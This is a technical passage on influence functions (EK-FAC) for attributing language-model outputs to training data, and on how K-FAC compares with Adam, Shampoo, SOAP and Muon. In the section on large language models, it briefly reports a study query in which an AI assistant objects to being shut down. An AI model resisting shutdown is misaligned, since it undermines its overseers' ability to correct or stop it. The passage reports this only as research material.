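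EK-FAC also can't correct wrong eigenvectors. If the estimated eigenvectors in the two-weight example are 45° away from the true ones, the measured curvature along each is the average of 4 and 0.25, or 2.125. The undamped score is then 6/2.125, or about 2.8, instead of 16.5. Because the two measured curvatures are equal, the score is just a rescaled dot product and no longer reflects which direction is flat.

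The correction takes another pass over the data and more memory. For a layer with as many inputs as outputs, the two eigenvector matrices and Λ together take three times as much space as the weights. With four times as many outputs as inputs, they take 5.25 times as much.

### What the score predicts

The derivation assumes that training has reached the single minimum of a convex loss. That holds for regularized logistic regression, where influence scores match the effect of retraining without an example. For neural networks, the match is often poor. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch to five sources:

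- Retraining starts from fresh weights and can end in a different minimum, while the influence score starts from the trained weights.
- Damping penalizes movement away from the trained weights, and retraining has no such penalty.
- Training usually stops before the minimum, so further training would change the weights even with the same data.
- The score is a linear approximation to the effect of reweighting.
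- The solver only approximates the inverse.

In their neural networks, which ranged from small fully connected models to a two-layer transformer, the first three sources dominated. The last two were at least ten times smaller in most cases. Bae and colleagues concluded that the score is a fairly accurate answer to a different question. It approximates what they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which is the set of weights θ that minimizes

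(average change in predictions on the training data) + ε × (loss on the example) + ½λ‖θ − θ₀‖².

Here θ₀ denotes the trained weights, and a Bregman divergence, a distance derived from the loss, measures the change in predictions. The PBRF describes how the model would change if one example counted more or less in the loss while its other predictions had to stay roughly the same.

To compare the two targets, Bae and colleagues removed random examples from MNIST training sets and correlated the influence scores with the actual changes in test loss:

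| Network | Retraining from fresh weights | Retraining from trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is sufficient for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. They also attribute part of the mismatch to retraining being a flawed standard, since some of the change comes from training for longer. But close agreement with the PBRF does not show that leaving an example out of training would have changed the output. Stronger damping makes the linear approximation and the solver more accurate, but it moves the PBRF further from retraining.

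### EK-FAC on large language models

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied EK-FAC to four language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The largest earlier application of influence functions had been to vision transformers with 300 million. Their procedure has four steps:

1. **Fit the factors, once per model.** Compute A and G from sampled labels, treating each token as a separate example as in K-FAC-expand, and find their eigenvectors. Then measure Λ with gradients summed over each whole sequence, which accounts for some of the correlation between tokens that K-FAC-expand ignores.
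2. **Choose the layers.** Grosse and colleagues scored only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and hold most of a transformer's parameters. This misses any influence through the attention weights.
3. **Narrow the candidates.** Computing a gradient for every training sequence would cost as much as pretraining. One option is to keep the 10,000 sequences that share the most distinctive words with the query, but this hides examples that are related only in meaning. The other is to scan a large random sample and use each training gradient for many queries at once. Grosse and colleagues scanned at least 10 million sequences this way and compressed the query gradients to fit them in memory.
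4. **Score.** Multiply the query gradient by the damped inverse once, then take its dot product with each candidate's gradient. The damping is a tenth of the layer's average curvature. In the two-weight example, this rule gives λ ≈ 0.21 and a score of 9.1.

EK-FAC sets the curvature blocks between layers to zero, so the total influence is a sum of separate scores for each layer. This total is also a sum of contributions from each token in the training sequence.

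Retraining language models would have taken too much compute, so Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against the PBRF on several small networks and, less exactly, on the model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster when there were several queries. Both were more accurate than the plain dot product. On the language model, the top sequences by dot product had no noticeable relation to the query, while those from EK-FAC clearly shared words with it.

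Their main findings from 2023 concern how models generalize:

- **Many small contributions.** In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. But in the eight queries they plotted for the largest model, no single sequence would have multiplied the probability of the completion by more than e, about 2.7.
- **More abstract links in larger models.** One query was a dialogue in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For the smallest model, the top 20 sequences merely shared short phrases with it, such as "continue existing". For the largest, the top sequence was a scene from a novel about a spaceship's computer and the crew about to leave it behind.
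- **Transfer between languages.** English sequences had almost no influence on Korean and Turkish translations of a query in the smallest model, and progressively more in larger ones.
- **Sensitivity to word order.** A training sequence had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion.

These results apply to pretrained models that had not been fine-tuned, and the search covered only a fraction of the pretraining data. Grosse and colleagues also excluded high-scoring sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They could not tell whether such scores were errors.

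### When better curvature helps

Hong and colleagues tested directly whether a more accurate curvature matrix gives better influence scores. For each setting, they retrained their small digit classifiers about 5,000 times, using 100 random halves of the training data and 50 random seeds for each. They then measured how well the influence scores ranked the effects of these changes in the data. The exact Hessian did best or tied with the Gauss-Newton matrix, followed by the Gauss-Newton matrix without blocks between layers, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The following table shows how much each approximation contributed to the total loss of ranking quality, for the network of depth 8 and width 16:

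| Approximation | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton matrix for the Hessian | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| No blocks between layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Kronecker eigenvectors | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| Kronecker eigenvalues | 18% | 24% | 39% |

EK-FAC avoids the loss in the last row, which is substantial at every stage. But the approximations that distort the inverse most don't always hurt attribution most. At 1,000 epochs, dropping the blocks between layers causes 8% of the error in the inverse but 47% of the loss in ranking quality, and EK-FAC doesn't correct this. Hong and colleagues discarded curvatures below 0.0001 instead of using damping, so these shares may differ in normal use.

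Results on language models are much less favourable. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions did poorly in most of their tasks. They blame errors in the approximate inverse, uncertain convergence during fine-tuning, and the more basic problem that changes in a model's weights need not correspond to changes in its behaviour. A better curvature approximation could fix only the first of these problems.

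In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) asked whether high-scoring sentences contain the property that a query tests. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained second models without the sentences containing a given grammatical construction or fact, which confirmed which abilities came from those sentences. They then ranked about 5 million sentences with K-FAC and two methods that need less computation. The top sentences were relevant on average, but not all of them contained the target property. The proportion that did varied with the property, the model size and the method. In their experience, the eigenvalue correction did not clearly improve attribution, so they used plain K-FAC. This does not contradict Hong and colleagues, because Sindlinger and colleagues compressed the gradients first and measured relevance instead of the effect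 of retraining.

Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Documents supporting a fact were among the 500 highest-ranked in only 30% to 55% of cases.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, give a reason for such failures that has little to do with curvature. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, such as the value a made-up function always returns, so they knew exactly which documents had taught each fact. They then measured recall, the share of these documents that a method ranked at the top. TRAK, which works with compressed gradients, reached about 0.9 with one document per fact but fell below 0.1 with 50. EK-FAC fell from 0.70 to 0.45, and the other gradient-based methods were below 0.35 with 50 documents per fact. On a second task, with invented sorting rules, no gradient-based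 method exceeded 0.32.

BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, did well throughout. The task was easy for it because each function name appears only in the documents about that function. But the gradient methods missed links that were plainly in the text. Yu and colleagues found that only a few tokens in each document state the fact, and that cross-entropy gives those tokens very small gradients once the model has learned them. If the model predicts a token with probability p, the cross-entropy gradient is 1 − p times the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), so at p = 0.99 it is a hundred times smaller.

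They therefore used log-odds gradients and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In a test with 50 documents per fact and added distractors, the plain dot product's recall rose from 0.01 to 0.30 with token selection alone, 0.35 with log-odds alone and 1.00 with both. The dot product uses no curvature, so the choice of loss and tokens mattered more in this test than the inverse curvature. Log-odds gradients also improved the results of EK-FAC, TRAK and the dot product on an existing benchmark that measures the effect of retraining.

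A method can find the right document without accurately estimating its effect. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared the rankings of 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models. Methods of the same kind, such as those based on gradients, agreed moderately, but agreement between different kinds, such as gradients and keyword overlap, was low and depended on the task. A keyword search that retrieves the same top documents as EK-FAC may therefore rank the rest of the data very differently.

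Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse. They add noise to gradient steps to sample many sets of weights near the trained ones. For each sample, they record the loss on the training example and the loss on the query. If the two losses rise and fall together, the example has a strong influence on the query. In retraining experiments, the method matched the best classical influence functions and often did better than strong baselines.

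The choice between the two depends partly on the workload. EK-FAC needs a lot of initial computation, which grows with the cube of the layer width, but can then score many queries with little more. The Bayesian method skips this initial computation, but needs forward passes over all the training examples and queries for every sampled set of weights. Kreer and colleagues recommend it for small numbers of queries and for scores between individual tokens. The Bayesian method also covers attention and normalization layers. Its errors come from imperfect sampling, while the Kronecker error in EK-FAC remains no matter how much data is used to estimate the factors.

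### Checking a score by retraining

The most direct way to check influence scores is to remove the highest-scoring examples, retrain, and see whether the output changes more than when other examples are removed. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give a good example of this test. They used EK-FAC to find sentences that help a language model with 67 million parameters learn 15 grammatical phenomena, excluding sentences that contain the phenomenon itself. For each phenomenon, they removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained the model from scratch.

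Several controls make the result convincing:

- A second model lost 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency, and a third lost the top 60,000 by BM25.
- Each new model started from the same initial weights as the original and saw the data in the same order, which removes much of the random variation between runs.
- The test sentences were different from the queries that produced the scores.
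- They repeated the experiment with five initializations.

Removing the high-scoring sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the matched random ones for every phenomenon and initialization. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the high-scoring sentences also lowered accuracy more than removing those selected by BM25. The effect was specific to each phenomenon, since removing its own sentences lowered its accuracy by a median of 11.4 points relative to the original model, compared with 0.3 points for removing another phenomenon's sentences.

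In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on fine-tuning and got a much weaker result. For four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they used EK-FAC to find examples that affect how often a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting 2.5% of the fine-tuning data or doubling its weight had inconsistent effects, sometimes the opposite of what was predicted. This may be because these models had already learned much of the behaviour in pretraining, whereas those of Dai and colleagues learned everything from the corpus under test.

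Luo and colleagues then kept the same questions but rewrote the answers to encourage or discourage declining. This shifted behaviour in the intended direction, much more than rewriting randomly chosen examples did. The scores had identified examples where changing the answer had a large effect, even though they failed to predict the effect of deleting those examples.

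## Choosing between K-FAC, Adam and newer optimizers

K-FAC can train a network in fewer steps than SGD, but it has not become a standard optimizer. In 2020, practitioners still trained nearly all modern networks with variants of SGD or Adam. In the talk *Why Isn't Everyone Using Second-Order Optimization?*, Grosse (2020) named three obstacles: difficult implementation, the implicit regularization of gradient descent, and gradient noise. Grosse called all three significant, "though not in the ways commonly believed".

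Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so weights with large gradients do not get larger updates. AdamW, the usual version for language models, applies weight decay separately from this scaling.

### Implementation and memory

Adam needs only the gradient, which every training framework already computes. K-FAC also needs each layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs, so the code has to capture both during training. Each type of layer, such as a convolution or a transformer layer, needs its own rule for forming A and G.

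K-FAC also uses more memory than Adam. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has 67 million weights, and Adam stores two numbers for each, or 134 million in total. K-FAC stores the matrices A, with 4,096² entries, and G, with 16,384², for a total of 285 million. Storing their inverses as well doubles this to 570 million, and momentum adds another 67 million.

Adam's state is easier to divide among machines too. Each weight's update depends only on that weight's own values, so a training system can split the state anywhere. Matrix methods need the whole matrix to compute an update. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, a study from NVIDIA, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) therefore sort the weight matrices by size and distribute them among the GPUs. Each GPU updates its own matrices and sends the results to the others during the next forward pass, so most of the communication overlaps with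 computation.

### Implicit regularization

When a model has more weights than it needs to fit its training data, many settings of the weights fit equally well, and the optimizer determines which one training reaches. Suppose a linear model has two weights, both starting at zero, and trains on a single example with inputs (2, 1) and target 5. Gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the inputs and stops at (2, 1), the smallest weights that fit. Dividing each weight's gradient by its curvature, which is 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second, leads to (1.25, 2.5) instead. Both solutions predict 5 on the training example, but on a new input of (1, 0), the first predicts 2 and the second predicts 1.25.

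The bias toward small weights is implicit regularization, because the loss has no term that penalizes large weights. Whether it helps on new data depends on the task. A preconditioner changes this bias, so an optimizer that lowers the training loss faster can still produce a model that does worse on new data.

### Gradient noise and batch size

The gradient from one batch is a noisy estimate of the true gradient, and a preconditioner amplifies the noise along with the signal. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, studied this with a noisy quadratic model. Its loss is a sum of terms ½hθ², one per direction, where h is the curvature and θ is the distance from the minimum. The gradient in each direction is hθ plus noise with variance c/B, where B is the batch size. With a step size of α, the expected loss in one direction after t steps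 is

(1 − αh)²ᵗ × (initial loss) + [1 − (1 − αh)²ᵗ] × αc / (2B(2 − αh)).

The first term is the remaining initial error, and the second approaches a floor that depends on the noise. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse curvature replaces h with 1 and c with c/h, which speeds up progress in flat directions but raises their noise floor.

In a flat direction with h = c = 0.01, an initial loss of 0.005 and α = 1, gradient descent covers 1% of the remaining distance per step. The preconditioned step covers all of it, but its noise floor is 0.5/B instead of 0.0025/B. With a batch of 1,000, preconditioning lowers the loss to 0.0005 in one step, while gradient descent takes about 115. With a batch of 1, the preconditioned step raises the loss to 0.5. Reducing its step size to 0.002 would lower the floor to 0.0005, but each step would then cover only 0.2% of the distance.

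Zhang and colleagues simulated training on a quadratic loss with 10,000 dimensions, where gradient noise was proportional to curvature. Preconditioning greatly reduced the number of training steps at large batch sizes and gave a small, constant improvement at small ones. They then trained four image classifiers and a two-layer transformer, tuning each optimizer separately at every batch size. K-FAC had the largest critical batch size in every case, followed by Adam and then SGD with momentum. The differences were clearest for the transformer.

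This conflicts with the results of Ma and colleagues from the same year. They ran 64 trials per batch size, while Zhang and colleagues ran 100 or 200, so less thorough tuning may explain some of the disagreement. The choice of measure also matters. For one classifier with batch normalization, the gaps between optimizers became much smaller when Zhang and colleagues counted the steps needed to reach a target training accuracy instead of a target validation accuracy. Both groups counted steps rather than time.

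### What Shampoo, SOAP and Muon measure

Like K-FAC, Shampoo, SOAP and Muon treat a layer's weights as a matrix, but they need only the gradient V. They don't require capturing inputs and output gradients or deriving rules for each type of layer.

Shampoo keeps running averages of two products, L = VVᵀ and R = VᵀV, and takes the step

L^(−1/4) V R^(−1/4).

K-FAC forms its products for each example and then averages them, while Shampoo averages the gradient over the batch before forming its products. Suppose a layer has one weight and the batch has two examples, both with input 1, whose output gradients are +1 and −1. K-FAC gets A = G = 1, but the batch gradient is 0, so Shampoo adds nothing to L or R. Shampoo also uses the training labels, so its factors approximate the empirical Fisher.

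The fourth roots make Shampoo's correction weaker than K-FAC's full inverse. For a single weight with a constant gradient v, both L and R equal v², so the step is v/|v|. As with Adam, its length does not depend on the size of the gradient.

SOAP uses L and R only for their eigenvectors. It rotates the gradient into the basis they form, runs Adam in that basis and rotates the resulting update back. This resembles EK-FAC, with L and R in place of K-FAC's factors.

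Muon stores only the momentum matrix. At each step, it uses a few matrix multiplications to keep the matrix's singular vectors (the directions it acts along) but make its singular values (its strength in each direction) nearly equal. For example, diag(3, 0.1) becomes roughly diag(1, 1). Shampoo gives the same result if it uses only the current gradient. For V = diag(3, 0.1), both L and R are diag(9, 0.01), and the step is diag(1, 1). Muon therefore acts like Shampoo with no memory of past gradients beyond the momentum.

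The table below shows the storage for the layer with 67 million weights, including momentum and any inverses or roots. The SOAP figure uses a formula from *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (Yu, Heo and colleagues, 2026).

| Optimizer | What it measures | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | Momentum matrix | 67 million |
| AdamW | Each weight's gradient and its square | 134 million |
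| K-FAC | Inputs and output gradients of each example | 637 million |
| Shampoo | Products of the batch gradient with itself | 637 million |
| SOAP | The same products, plus Adam's averages | 705 million |

### Whether K-FAC's gains come from curvature

Benzing (2022), in *Gradient Descent on Neurons and its Link to Approximate Second-order Optimization*, argued that K-FAC's performance does not come from approximating second-order updates. K-FAC clearly outperformed exact second-order updates in Benzing's experiments, which is hard to explain if it works by approximating them. Benzing proposed that K-FAC instead approximates gradient descent on the outputs of neurons.

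Suppose we want each example's outputs s to move by −g, their direction of steepest descent. No single change to the weights can do this for every example, but the least-squares fit is −VA⁻¹, which is K-FAC's step without G⁻¹. Strong damping has almost the same effect as removing G⁻¹, because G plus a large multiple of the identity is close to a multiple of the identity. In the earlier example with two inputs and two outputs, removing G⁻¹ changes the preconditioned gradient from [[2, −1], [−2, 4]] to [[2, −1], [−1, 2]], which still corrects for overlapping inputs but no longer for output curvature.

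A result on SOAP is consistent with this view. Yu, Heo and colleagues removed the factor for the outputs and kept the one for the inputs, and their version matched SOAP's loss on language models with 124 to 760 million parameters. But their version still scales each output separately, and they attribute its success to output curvature being nearly diagonal, so the result doesn't show that output curvature is irrelevant.

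Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, found that accurate curvature helps. They trained language models with up to 150 million parameters using nearly exact Gauss-Newton steps. To avoid forming the Gauss-Newton matrix, they replaced the network with a linear approximation and the loss with a quadratic one, then ran Muon on the resulting problem. They then searched along the direction this produced to choose the step length. A layerwise version solved a separate problem for each layer, ignoring curvature between layers.

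To reach the same validation loss, the full method took 54 steps, the layerwise method took 78, and SOAP took 292. Most of SOAP's disadvantage therefore comes from approximations within layers, as did most of K-FAC's error in Hong and colleagues' digit classifiers.

These step counts do not mean that training is shorter. The full method used batches of 240 million tokens and ran Muon on about 131,000 tokens at a time, which implies roughly 1,800 Muon steps inside each Gauss-Newton step. SOAP did about as well as the full method at batches of up to 4 million tokens.

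Abreu and colleagues did not test K-FAC, so their results do not contradict Benzing's explanation of how it works. Accurate curvature can reduce the number of training steps at very large batch sizes even if K-FAC is fast for a different reason.

### Results on language models

Shampoo was an early sign that matrix methods could compete in practice. A distributed version won the external-tuning track of the first AlgoPerf competition, which compares training algorithms on a fixed set of tasks. Abreu and colleagues put its margin over Adam at 28%.

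Khona and colleagues tested Muon and SOAP on much larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters and 3 trillion training tokens. Both consistently outperformed AdamW, whose results worsened as the batch grew. They used the largest batches, 100 million tokens, on a 30-billion-parameter model. At 72 billion parameters, Muon with about 50 million tokens per batch reached a lower loss than AdamW with 25 million. The Muon model averaged higher than the AdamW model on coding benchmarks (63.5 compared with 59.0) but lower on mathematics (80.8 compared with 84.0).

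The larger models in these tests were mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks. If each token uses 8 of 256 experts, each expert processes about 3% of the batch on average. Very large batches therefore mainly test the layers that process every token, and the results may not apply to models without experts.

Standard SOAP diverged when training a model with 8 billion parameters because it refreshed its eigenvectors only every 10 steps and left out the current gradient. Refreshing them at every step with the current gradient fixed this. K-FAC also reuses old inverses to save time, so it might need a similar change, but Khona and colleagues did not test this. They found that a SOAP variant with a different estimate of the factors performed slightly better than Muon, and they recommend it when memory is not a constraint. This small difference is uncertain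 because they matched the optimizers by update size rather than fully tuning each one.

SOAP's extra time per step can cancel its advantage on smaller models. In tests by Yu, Heo and colleagues on models with 760 million parameters, training took 15% longer with Muon than with AdamW, and 131% longer with SOAP. SOAP ended with a lower loss than AdamW (2.791 compared with 2.847), but took more than twice as long to reach AdamW's final loss than AdamW did.

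Some developers have adopted Muon for their main models. DeepSeek used it for most parts of its V4 models because it converged faster and was more stable, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The company still used AdamW for the embeddings, the output layer and the normalization weights. For a later model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes splitting the query and key weights by attention head before applying Muon, so that each head gets its own preconditioner. It cites the large models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 as further evidence that this helps.

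A model with a lower pretraining loss can still be worse after fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 30 to 600 million parameters with Muon and with AdamW, then fine-tuned them on four datasets and measured how much each model learned and forgot. Muon always gave the lower pretraining loss, but with enough pretraining data, the AdamW models had a better trade-off between learning and forgetting. On a set of mathematics questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 pretraining tokens per parameter for the smallest model and at 10 for the largest.

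Li, Gai and colleagues ran about 29,000 fine-tuning experiments, so the reversal is unlikely to come from a poor choice of settings. Whether it continues in models hundreds of times larger is unknown. At small scale, the reversal confirms that the choice of optimizer can affect a model in ways that don't show up in its training loss.

### K-FAC's factors in new optimizers

Muon gives every direction in the momentum matrix nearly the same weight, whatever its curvature. Two optimizers from 2026 use K-FAC's factors to change this.

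Che's Go-Muon multiplies the momentum by A^(−1/4) and G^(−1/4) on its two sides, applies Muon's operation and then multiplies by the same matrices again. It refreshes the factors every four steps, which took about 20% less time per step than refreshing them at every step. The main tests trained three-layer transformers of width 128 for 1,000 steps. Go-Muon's average training loss was 0.38% lower than Muon's on one text collection and 3.71% lower on another. Che did not measure performance on held-out text, and chose the rule for selecting the learning rate in the first comparison after seeing results. In a separate test on modular addition, with one random seed for each modulus, Go-Muon reached 99% accuracy on unseen sums after 290 steps, while Muon took 2,320.

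*Beyond the Matrix Sign* (Zhang, Sun and Liu, 2026) introduces Quadratic Spectral Descent, which minimizes a quadratic model of the loss while limiting the largest singular value of the step. The model takes its curvature from K-FAC, but the method only multiplies by the Kronecker factors A and G and never inverts them. It approximates the step with three rounds of Muon's orthogonalization.

Suppose two directions both have a gradient of 3, with curvatures of 1 and 10, and the step limit in each direction is 1. Muon moves by 1 in both directions. Undamped K-FAC moves by 3 and 0.3, and Quadratic Spectral Descent moves by 1 and 0.3. Quadratic Spectral Descent therefore keeps K-FAC's short step in the high-curvature direction but limits the long step in the low-curvature one, where underestimating the curvature could do the most harm.

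Zhang, Sun and Liu tested the method on language models with 124 and 350 million parameters. Each step took about 6% longer than with Muon, but training reached the same loss in 8.49% less time on the smaller model and 7.4% less on the larger. These results are better evidence than the Go-Muon tests because they include validation loss and running time. But the models are small, and the larger one was trained only once with each optimizer.

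### When to use K-FAC

AdamW and Muon are the safer choices for language-model pretraining because both have worked on large models, while none of the large comparisons above included K-FAC. EK-FAC can compute its factors after training with any optimizer, so you don't need to train with K-FAC to trace a model's outputs to its training data.

K-FAC makes more sense when layers are narrow enough that inverting their factors takes little compute, large batches are easy to obtain, and the task requires a very low final error. Neural-network quantum chemistry often meets these conditions. For example, FermiNet (Pfau, Spencer and colleagues, 2020) represents the quantum state of a molecule's electrons and is trained with K-FAC. Its training data are electron positions sampled from the network's own distribution, so there is no fixed dataset to overfit. Small errors in the energy matter because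 chemists need to calculate small differences between large energies.

Physics-informed neural networks are trained to satisfy a differential equation, so their loss contains derivatives of the network with respect to its inputs. The usual K-FAC derivation does not cover these derivatives. In 2024, Dangel, Müller and Zeinhofer extended K-FAC to them by treating the computation of the derivatives as a network with shared weights. The resulting optimizers consistently outperformed first-order methods in their tests. SOAP is simpler to try first because it needs only the gradient and no special derivation. Abreu and colleagues cite a 2025 study that used SOAP to train physics-informed networks.
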